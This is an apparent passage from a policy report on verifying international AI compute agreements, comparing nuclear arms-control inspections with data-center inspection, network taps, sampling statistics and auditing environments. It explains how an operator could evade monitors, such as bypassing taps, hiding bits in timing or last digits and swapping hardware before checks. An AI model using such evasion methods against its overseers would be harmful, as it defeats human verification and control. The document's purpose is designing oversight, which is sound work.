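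The same ambiguity would arise if an AI developer refused to let inspectors see its model weights. The developer might be protecting its own work or concealing that it had copied a competitor's. If an agreement limits only the amount of computation, inspectors have no reason to find out which, and the parties should decide beforehand whether they accept leaving that question unanswered.

### Counting covered warheads under New START

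New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. A single missile can carry several, so inspectors had to check how many were on it. Because the shape and arrangement of warheads are secret, the treaty's protocol allowed the host to cover them, as long as the covers did not stop inspectors from counting.

At the start of an inspection, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host opened its front section and showed them the covered objects. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The number of objects that might be warheads could not exceed the declared number.

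One inspection of this kind proves little about the other missiles at a base. If 10 of 150 missiles each carried an extra warhead, a single inspection would have a 7 percent chance of finding one of them. Ten inspections of independently chosen missiles would raise the chance to about half if the violation continued throughout. Much of the protection came from requiring the host to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

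The covers caused disputes under an earlier treaty, START I. The US State Department complained in its 2005 compliance report that Russia's covers, and how it placed them, had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming the number of warheads. Even a legitimate cover can be too big, so the parties need to agree on its dimensions as well as the right to use it.

The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under New START before stopping them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed them. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The counting method had worked for years, but it depended on both governments wanting the inspections to continue.

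### Attribute checks, template checks and information barriers

A state cheating on a limit on deployed warheads wants to show inspectors too few, but a state cheating on an agreement to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Counting covered objects would not expose the fakes, so inspectors need evidence that each object is a real warhead.

A warhead's radiation could provide this evidence, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons with recognizable energies. But the same measurements can reveal secret details of the weapon's composition, mass and internal arrangement. Sharing these details with inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries make them. Laboratories therefore developed the information barrier, a device that measures the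 radiation, processes the data internally and displays only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

An **attribute check** tests whether an object has certain agreed properties. The Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, planned to check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a minimum. Inspectors would see a green light if a container passed, but would not learn the exact mass. Any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass, so the test can't distinguish a warhead from such a substitute. The three parties developed the technology and a model legal agreement, but the United States and Russia never put their material under the system.

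A **template check** compares the radiation from an object with a recording from a genuine warhead of the same type. It is harder to fool because the whole pattern has to match, but the recording is secret, and someone must be sure that the recorded warhead was real. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technique) used a detector that distinguishes gamma-ray energies very finely, connected to a computer with no permanent memory for the data. Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) used a simpler detector with lower resolution. A coarse measurement reveals less if it leaks, but it is also easier to forge.

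The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, examined whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries switched roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain supplying the inspectors. They followed a mock weapon through dismantlement, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The exercise showed that inspectors could keep track of an object from room to room without seeing its secrets. But the inspectors had to rely on the host's word that the object was a weapon when they first saw it.

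### Why neither side trusted the device

All these information barriers shared the weakness that each side suspected the other of tampering with the electronics. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors have to worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake, and if the inspectors bring it, the host has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter that carries the measurement out of the building.

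Joint construction reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the device must be stored between visits, and whoever guards it can alter it. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not let it leave the site, since it might retain some trace of the measurement. The inspectors therefore can't take home and examine the device whose result they must trust.

One remedy is to build several identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart in their own laboratory, much as the receiver in Aumann and Lindell's protocol opens some of the scrambled programs. This works against a host that has altered one or two devices. It is less effective against a flaw built into a chip at the factory, because every copy would contain it and the inspectors might not recognize it.

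Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to get around this problem by using old hardware. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes their prototype, built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. Manufacturers made the original chips long before anyone could have planned to sabotage a future inspection, and a laboratory can examine their few thousand transistors under a microscope. An inspector can hardly do the same with an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. A processor as simple as the 6502 might still sign a record or operate a seal at a data center, but it could not repeat part of a training run.

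### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid the electronics in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an item the host has presented for dismantlement matches a genuine warhead.

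The host sends a beam of neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors. Normally this would produce an X-ray-like picture that revealed the design. To prevent that, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count it expects. For example, if a detector behind the genuine warhead should register about 1,400 neutrons and the agreed total is 5,000, the host preloads it with about 3,600. The final picture of a genuine warhead is therefore uniform, with about 5,000 counts everywhere.

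A fake would produce an uneven picture. If it let 1,700 neutrons through at that position, the total would be 5,300 instead of 5,000. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000, or 71, so inspectors would notice a surplus of 300, which is more than four times the usual variation.

The random variation could itself leak the secret. If the preload were exactly 3,600 every time, all the variation would come from the 1,400 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and repeated measurements would reveal that number. The preload therefore has to vary in the same way as a real neutron count, which follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When *m* is the average number of neutrons that pass through,

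*Poisson(5,000 − m) + Poisson(m) = Poisson(5,000)*.

The total has the same average and variation whatever *m* is, so an inspector who sees only the totals learns nothing about *m*.

The host might still try to cheat by choosing a preload that makes a fake look genuine. It must therefore prepare two sets of detectors that it claims are identical, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the sets are swapped and both pictures come out uneven. After five rounds with fresh detectors, a host that cheats each time has a 1 in 32 chance of never being caught. A host that is caught also reveals information, because the uneven picture shows how the objects differ.

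The detectors can work without electronics. They contain tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which the inspectors count. In *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the idea with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. The system distinguished matching arrangements from different ones without revealing the pattern of the cubes.

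This experiment supports the physics, but it was far from an inspection of a real weapon. If an honest host positioned a warhead slightly wrong, the resulting uneven image could reveal part of its design. The comparison also requires a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might obtain one by choosing it at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country would not arm its own missiles with fakes.

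### Where software differs from weapons

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes from the nuclear record that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. This would require substantial preparation, including secure and affordable ways to check what hardware does without exposing private information. His argument concerns AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, and the nuclear comparison is a good one for the chips themselves.

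Surprise visits are of little use for checking what computers are running unless network taps have already been recording the traffic. An enrichment plant needs more than two hours to reconnect a cascade, but a data center operator can stop a training run and start a harmless one in minutes. Chemical production also leaves residues, while a computer that has overwritten its memory may keep no trace of the earlier work. In the five days that Part X can give a host, the example site could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the limit, and then delete every file.

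Models can also be copied, so a developer that deletes one in front of inspectors may still have it elsewhere, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves a country with one fewer. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and the exit rules for challenge inspections don't let inspectors search people leaving the site.

Models also change much faster than weapons. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, so one template could be used for many inspections. A developer may update its models every few weeks, and each update would need a new reference. But a digital file is far easier to check than a warhead, because comparing hashes requires no neutron beams and involves no random variation or badly positioned objects. The hard part is showing that the chips actually used that file.

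### Intelligence and inspection in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had much wider rights than any of the inspectors described so far. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On paper, it could go anywhere at any time. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and its investigation helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

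Iraq hid documents and equipment and obstructed inspectors at sites it called sensitive. One reason for the obstruction was Saddam Hussein's fear of espionage, which had some basis. In February 1998, the UN and Iraq signed a memorandum that set special rules for eight "presidential sites", where diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts, and American U-2 aircraft took photographs for it. Some inspectors carried radio scanners to pick up Iraqi guards talking about moving material before a search. This was a sensible way to find hidden weapons, but the guards belonged to the organizations that protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help someone find him.

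In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. If that account is right, even honest inspectors could not have assured Iraq that their equipment did only what they said. A data center operator would have the same reason to distrust a foreign monitoring device, and to insist on examining it and controlling every connection that leaves the site.

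UNSCOM had already withdrawn from Iraq when Gellman's report appeared. It left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included buildings of the security services that UNSCOM had investigated. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left.

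## Inspecting a data center in compartments

Inspectors at a data center need far less access than UNSCOM had in Iraq. They can count chips, look for signs of tampering and trace cables without reading any data. These checks are enough to establish whether the declared chips are in the building and whether the devices that record network traffic are properly connected. Inspectors need the traffic records to tell what the chips are computing.

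### Verification zones

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) develops an early version of this approach for military machines such as drones. An inspector might want to confirm that a person, rather than an AI, decides when a drone fires. Reading all of the drone's software would confirm this, but few militaries would allow it. Mittelsteadt therefore divides the machine into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. The weapons system belongs in a verification zone, while the fuel system can stay in a quarantine zone.

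Inspectors then trace where the weapons system gets its instructions. If any come from a quarantine zone, inspectors have to assume that an AI could have sent them. A "checkpoint", a short program at the border between zones, can block such instructions, so inspectors need to understand the checkpoint but not the software behind it.

The same presumption about closed zones would be useful at a data center. An operator could keep a room closed, but inspectors would assume it held AI chips until the operator proved otherwise, for instance by showing that the room had too little power and cooling to run them. The comparison with drones is limited, though, because a training run takes place inside the servers that an operator most wants to keep closed, whereas a drone's weapons system can sit in the open zone.

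Mittelsteadt also recognized that an operator could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. One of his remedies was to monitor the electromagnetic radiation a machine gives off as it runs, which varies with the software. At a data center, such signals could also carry secrets out of the building. Cankaya would therefore install sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals and send the inspecting party only an alarm.

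### The inspection step by step

If the example site's accelerators sit eight to a server and 32 to a rack, the site has 12,500 servers and 3,125 racks. The table shows how an inspection could proceed. Most of the steps come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), but the teams and record handling are illustrative. One team deals with chips, one with the network and one with the building.

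| Step | Who goes in | What the host may cover | What they record | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Nobody | Names of customers and projects | Operator lists every chip and supplies floor plans | Technical body gets the list and a hash of the plans, which stay on site |
| 2. Baseline visit | All three teams, with escorts | Screens, papers, customer names | Server counts, seal numbers, reference photographs | Technical body gets counts and seal numbers; photographs stay on site |
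| 3. Random choice of racks | One representative of each side | Nothing | The numbers drawn and the racks they select | Both sides, just before the checks |
| 4. Serial and tamper checks | Chip team, in pairs | Neighboring racks, network cables | Serial numbers, condition of seals | Technical body; chip maker confirms the serial numbers |
| 5. Cabling and monitoring devices | Network team | Insides of servers | Whether cables match the drawings and pass through taps | Technical body gets only the conclusion |
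| 6. Continuous watch | Building team or resident guards | Names of staff | Entries, exits, deliveries, alarms | Log stays on site; inspectors get its hash every day |

The declaration comes first so that inspectors have a fixed list to check. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register of chip owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. Filling it in would be harder, because they knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use.

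During the baseline visit, the teams compare the whole site with the declaration, so that later visits can concentrate on changes. At five minutes each, counting and sealing all 12,500 servers would take ten pairs of inspectors about 13 eight-hour days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors catalog the chips' identifiers, confirm that the site uses only approved models and check that its total computing power is below the agreed limit. It also proposes letting them examine the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. These logs and records reveal much more than serial numbers do, so a compartmented inspection would send them to the auditing environment.

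Meanwhile, the building team looks for places that could hold undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the site's power consumption with what the declared chips should use. By their estimate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At a site that size, 10,000 extra chips would add 13 megawatts, but 1,000 would add only 1.3 megawatts, or 1 percent, which is easy to miss. The comparison is also difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. Because detailed power readings are sensitive, the comparison would take place in the auditing environment, and the team would receive only a verdict.

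If the operator chooses the racks, it might steer inspectors away from altered chips, but inspectors given the choice might target a rack that serves a military customer. To prevent this, each side can pick a secret number and give the other a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers, and a formula agreed on beforehand combines them to select the racks. If at least one side picked its number at random, neither could have arranged the result.

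Inspectors also need to check for both missing and extra chips. Scher and Thiergart propose choosing a random sample of chips from the register and checking that they are present. This can reveal missing chips but not extra ones, which aren't in the register. To find extra chips, inspectors would choose random positions on the floor plan and check whether the chips there appear in the register.

At each chosen rack, a pair from the chip team reads serial numbers and examines seals. Anyone can copy a label, so the pair might also have a chip sign a random number. Some chips, including H100s, contain a private key that could be used for this. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and anyone who extracted a key could make another chip pass as the original. Seals provide separate evidence, and Wasil and colleagues point to the numbered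 seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material, which show whether anyone has opened a container.

Researchers disagree about how much a tamper check can prove. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring features. This assumes that the features were trustworthy to begin with. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed, as does a method for scanning a chip and comparing its layout with the published design. Cankaya is more skeptical and would never trust a chip, even after an inspection, unless the party relying on it had made it domestically. In Cankaya's design, inspectors mainly confirm that the monitoring devices are in the right places and wired correctly, and they don't look for flaws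 inside the chips.

That makes the cabling inspection especially important. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. The network team therefore follows every cable from the servers to the taps, without needing to open the servers. Both sides also test a sample of the inspecting party's sensors, since the operator will want to know that the sensors measure only what they should.

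Cabling can also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing them into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry a finished model's text answers to customers, but not the much larger volume of data that pods would have to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors could check this arrangement with visits and cameras, without access to any code. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from the use of finished models.

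The example site would have 782 pods, few enough for inspectors to check them all. But limits this strict might also prevent customers from generating images or video. The limits would have to be removed whenever the approvers allowed a large run, and the network team would then have to check the cabling again.

Everything the teams have checked can change after they leave, so the last step is ongoing monitoring. Cankaya would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, who enters the building, and which devices they touch. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras and point them at the chips. They think that if both sides could monitor the existing fences and cameras, these would probably be enough to stop anyone from removing chips.

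This monitoring produces sensitive information. A rival could use a list of everyone who enters the building to identify engineers to recruit, so the guards could record badge numbers and leave the matching names with the operator. Camera footage could also stay on site. The inspectors would hold its hashes and ask to see particular minutes if they found a broken seal.

### How many chips to check

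Let *p* be the share of chips that someone has altered and *n* the number that inspectors check. A chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of being unaltered. The probability that all *n* chips are unaltered is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*.

If 1 percent of the chips at the example site are altered, the probability that 300 checks find at least one is *P* = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are altered, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors need 3,000 to reach 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of chips altered.

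| Share altered | Altered chips at the site | Checks for a 95 percent chance | Time those chips need to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 30 | 289 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 79 years |

Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of diverted chips, because a data center capable of the largest training runs needs so many chips. The table supports this for violations of the example limit. An operator would have to alter about 8 percent of the site's chips to finish a forbidden run on them within a year, and fewer than 40 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered chip.

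A lower limit requires more checks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 1,000 altered chips could exceed in only 29 days. Network taps deserve closer attention than chips, since one altered tap could hide the traffic of many servers. Inspectors might reasonably check every tap and only a few hundred chips.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from the whole site. Checking entire racks is quicker but much less reliable. If an operator put all 1,000 altered chips in about 31 racks, inspectors who chose ten racks and checked all 320 chips would have only a 10 percent chance of finding any. Choosing 300 racks and checking one random chip in each would restore the 95 percent chance, but the inspectors would then visit almost a tenth of the racks, and the host would have more equipment to cover.

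It also assumes that a check never misses an altered chip. If inspectors recognize an altered chip only half the time, 300 checks give a 78 percent chance of finding at least one when 1 percent of chips are altered. If they cannot recognize the alteration at all, as with a well-hidden factory flaw, more checks do not help.

Finally, the operator must not be able to swap hardware after the draw. An operator with a day's notice of the chosen racks could put genuine chips in all of them. The two sides should therefore draw a few racks at a time, minutes before checking them, with cameras already recording the aisles.

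The disruption would be modest. If each check took one server offline for an hour, 300 checks would take up 2,400 chip-hours, or 0.1 percent of the site's daily capacity. The operator would need spare servers, though, because losing even one can interrupt a large training run.

### Separate teams or one mixed team

Dividing inspectors into separate teams limits what any one of them can leak. A spy on the chip team might learn the serial numbers in 300 racks but would not see how the network connects them. A rival would also need information from the network team to work out how a laboratory organizes its largest runs.

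This protection disappears if all the teams' findings reach the same government, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Separating the teams is more useful when the inspectors work for an independent technical body, and more useful still if they come from different countries.

The disadvantage is that each team may miss a violation when it sees only its own findings. Suppose the chip team finds all 100,000 declared accelerators. The network team finds 10,000 connections with nothing attached, which the operator says are for future expansion. The building team finds enough cooling for 110,000 accelerators, and the operator says the extra capacity is a reserve. Each explanation is plausible, but together the findings raise the possibility that the operator removed 10,000 undeclared accelerators before the visit.

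A single team that saw the whole site might notice the pattern at once, but each of its members would also leave with a fairly complete picture of it. A compromise is to have a small group at the site compare the teams' totals for each hall. The group would receive the numbers of chips, connections and cooling units, but no drawings or serial numbers, and could send a team back to any hall where the totals were inconsistent. This group would become an attractive target for spies, so its members should see as little else as possible.

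Whether there are three teams or one, the inspected party has to consider that the other side may have recruited some of the inspectors. Cankaya suggests that the inspected party could require every team to include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other. An inspector who wanted to plant a transmitter would then have to do it in front of a colleague with different loyalties. Mixed teams also protect the inspecting party, because an operator who wanted inspectors to overlook a broken seal would have to bribe more than one person.

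Pairing inspectors works better against sabotage and false reports than against leaks. Suppose each inspector independently has a 5 percent chance of secretly working for someone else. If two inspectors must sign every record, the chance that both are corrupt is only 0.25 percent. But the chance that at least one is corrupt is almost 10 percent, and although a second inspector can stop a colleague from taking photographs, they can't stop the colleague from memorizing what they see. For the example site, specialist teams made up of mixed pairs would be reasonable, so that every record has two signatures and no pair sees more than its own part of the site.

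### Routine, resident and short-notice inspections

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of inspection: periodic visits, continuous monitoring by inspectors stationed at the site, and challenge inspections at short notice. Arms control offers precedents for each. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, START I provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections, though no state has done so.

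Routine visits are well suited to finding lasting changes, such as a broken seal or an altered chip, which may still be evident a month later. They are much less likely to interrupt a violation. Inspectors would have to make about 38 visits a year at random times to have a 95 percent chance of arriving at least once during a 29-day training run. A fixed visit every four weeks would always fall within such a run, but the operator would know the date and could pause the run and restore the cables beforehand.

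At 38 visits a year, it may be simpler for inspectors to stay on site. Resident inspectors can watch deliveries and repairs, and respond to an alarm within minutes. They also learn far more than visitors do, including when staff work late and which customers come to the building. Familiarity may make them less suspicious of the operator, or easier for the operator to recruit. Rotating them every few months would reduce these risks, but each rotation would increase the number of people who know the site.

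Short-notice inspections work best against violations that take a long time to undo. Moving 10,000 accelerators means emptying more than 300 racks, which is hard to do in a day without leaving traces. But an operator can reconnect a fiber-optic cable that bypasses a tap in minutes, so even two hours' warning would be enough to hide the bypass, and only continuous monitoring of the cabling would help.

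Cost also affects how often inspectors can visit. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. In a remote inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk through it with a video camera. This is cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now produce synthetic video. Avellar suggests first checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. An anomaly could then trigger a video inspection or a visit. Her proposals are for enforcing American export controls, but the same sequence could help an international inspectorate decide where to send its teams.

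Proposals also differ on how many sites need inspectors. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. He notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing such secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to cover relatively small data centers too.

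Covering small sites would greatly increase the work, because the number of checks depends on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the size of the site. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the example site, but inspectors would need about 300 checks at each site, or 6,000 in total, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent alteration at each site. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a smaller number of data centers, where their owners could still use them remotely. This would reduce the work of inspection, but it would also put more companies' secrets in the same building.

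## Checking workloads without revealing them

Once inspectors have confirmed that every cable runs through a network tap, they can use records of the traffic to find out what the chips compute. Cankaya's design keeps the taps simple and saves the complicated checking for later. This leaves little on the live network for a hacker to attack and lets the inspecting party recheck old records when it has better software.

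### One request through the system

Suppose a customer of the example site asks a model on the permitted list to summarize a contract. The request goes to one pod of accelerators. If each pod has 256 accelerators, the site has about 390 pods, each with a tap on its link to the outside.

The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It doesn't identify where the customer's request begins or ends, because other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands share the same link. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, processors from parties that distrust each other check each hash. At this point the inspected party has the contract and the summary, as it would without any inspection, and the inspecting party has nothing.

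The hashes leave the site on an optical fiber that splits in two, so both parties receive and store the same ones. The tap sends no timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide information in their last digits. Each party records the arrival times itself. The inspected party also hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results to confirm that the tap sent the correct hashes and no other data. The inspecting party can tell that data crossed the link, but not what the data contained. It can also count the hashes to estimate how busy the pod is, unless the taps send them at a constant rate.

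The inspected party keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what it says each stretch of traffic contained. It may give the inspecting party a shorter version that, for example, labels hashes 4,001 to 4,200 as an answer to a customer and the next 900 as a file transfer. The inspecting party then knows what kind of record it can challenge, but not the contents. It doesn't have to trust the labels, because the auditing environment will compare them with the traffic.

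Storing the records could become expensive. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 accelerators answer about 17 billion requests a day, which would mean 8.5 billion at the example site. At 10 kilobytes per request and answer, that is 85 terabytes a day. If other traffic made the total a hundred times larger, a month of records would fill about 255 petabytes. Regenerating the traffic on demand would save space, but ordinary operating systems don't always split the same data into packets the same way, so the regenerated packets might not match the originals. The parties therefore need to agree on how long the operator must keep its records.

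Some time later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random and sends them into the auditing environment. The inspecting party learns nothing new by doing this, and the inspected party finds out which records it has to produce only when it is too late to alter them.

The inspected party feeds the chosen traffic into the auditing environment, together with the manifest entries and the technical details of the original computation. The computers there check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the packets and recover the contract and the summary. They then run the contract through the declared model again. If this produces the same summary, they test whether the exchange followed the rules. The inspecting party's computer has processed the contract, but the inspecting party still knows nothing about it. The inspected party has learned only what its own computer concluded.

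If the computers' verdicts match, the environment releases the result to both parties. For a record that passes, the release might contain only the challenged hashes. Both parties then know that the traffic matched the operator's declaration, that the declared model produced the answer, and that the exchange passed the agreed tests. The inspecting party never learns what the contract said or who sent it.

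A check can fail in three ways. If the inspected party can't produce a record that matches the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the workload, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers in the auditing environment reach different verdicts, nothing leaves the environment. The last two cases require an investigation because they could also happen at an honest site.

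If 300 randomly chosen requests all pass, the inspecting party can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all requests broke the rules. But at 8.5 billion requests a day, 1 percent is 85 million. Random sampling therefore works well for detecting a banned model that serves many customers, but poorly for finding one person using a permitted model to plan an attack.

### What the taps miss

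Taps record only what crosses a pod's boundary, so a pod could run a computation and keep the result inside without leaving any trace in the hashes. This matters little for the example limit of 10^26 operations, which a pod of 256 accelerators would need about 31 years to reach. It matters more under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a single pod could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 113 days.

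One remedy is to compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done. At the rate Cankaya assumes, a pod could answer about 22 million requests a day. If its records show 12 million, the inspecting party can ask what the accelerators did the rest of the time.

Another is a memory challenge, in which a device requests a random piece of the data a server is supposed to hold and times the reply. A slow reply suggests the data came from somewhere else. To show that nothing is hidden in a pod, the operator can fill its memory with random data and let the device request pieces of it. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives hours, so this is more practical as an occasional check.

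An operator might also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would aim to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, because stopping them entirely is much harder. This limit would prevent the operator from secretly exporting a two-terabyte model, which would take about 500 years at one kilobit per second. The operator could still secretly use a model, because a 1,000-word answer would take less than a minute to send at that rate.

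Auditors also can't fully check models that use the internet. The traffic records include whatever a website sent back, so auditors can repeat the model's side of the exchange, but they can't tell what an outside computer did with the model's messages. Harack and colleagues warn that this problem may have no solution.

### Inside the auditing environment

The auditing environment is the most sensitive part of the design, because the inspecting party's computer handles customer data and model weights there. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. With warhead information barriers, neither side trusted a single shared device, so Cankaya would use at least three separate clusters of computers.

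The check uses three clusters, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspecting party, and one by a third party. Each has its own trusted computing base, with hardware and software from different suppliers, and none is connected to an outside network. Optical splitters give all three the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match. The inspecting party relies on its cluster to prevent a false pass, and the inspected party relies on its cluster to block any output other than the correct verdict. If two clusters disagree, the third gives a first indication of which one is wrong.

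This protection fails if all three clusters share a flaw. Since TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, it may be hard to find three sets of fast chips with nothing in common. Cankaya proposes pairing fast, untrusted accelerators with a small, trusted computer in each cluster. The small computer gives the accelerators the model and the input, but not the answer the operator claims. It then compares their result with the claim, and a sabotaged accelerator can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed answer.

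The only parts that both sides must trust are optical components simple enough to inspect. On the one-way link that carries challenges into the environment, the sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The inspected party also monitors the link through a splitter, which can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, so it would notice any light traveling backward.

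A splitter gives the inspected party an exact copy of the outgoing verdict to compare with its own cluster's result. A dishonest device could still hide a message in the color or timing of the light, so the inspected party passes the signal through a converter that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a time unrelated to the original. Because the converter might change the verdict, a second splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the inspecting party's cluster.

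A deliberate fault can still leak one bit. If someone programmed the inspecting party's cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever a record mentions a particular ministry, the clusters' outputs would differ for such a record and no verdict would come out. The inspecting party would learn from the missing verdict that the record mentioned the ministry. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

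The one-bit figure assumes that the clusters retain nothing between checks. A cluster that stored a secret could convey ten bits of it just by selecting which one of 1,024 checks to spoil. Wiping the memory after every check would prevent this, so the agreement needs to require both wiping and a limit on faults.

### Why a repeated calculation can give a different answer

Re-execution is useful only if an honest operator's results can be reproduced. This is difficult because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how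 many requests it is processing together.

Auditors could accept answers that nearly match, but a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide messages in the last digits or to run undeclared work alongside the declared work. Rounding differences might also cause the three clusters to disagree about an honest record.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that differences between repeated runs are mostly predictable. Runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. A100 chips from two cloud companies gave identical results. The content of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results. Most of these conditions are fixed while a model is in use, so the operator only has to record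 the batch size for each pass through the model. An earlier method that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20 percent.

Auditors don't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. The program is a proof of concept and isn't optimized for speed. Rounding was unpredictable mainly when software added numbers in whatever order they became ready, which varies from run to run. This affected only some compressed models, and switching software fixed it in the case tested.

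*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of what an operator needs to record, including driver versions, the order of requests and any stored results from earlier requests, but warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical output. A busy commercial service changes more often than a controlled experiment, so until a trial at a working site shows how common mismatches are, auditors should expect some even when the operator is honest.

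Re-execution can also check training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests this on fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. The operator seals records of the data and weights, and a checker repeats selected intervals of the training. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the repeated intervals matched exactly in the tested environments.

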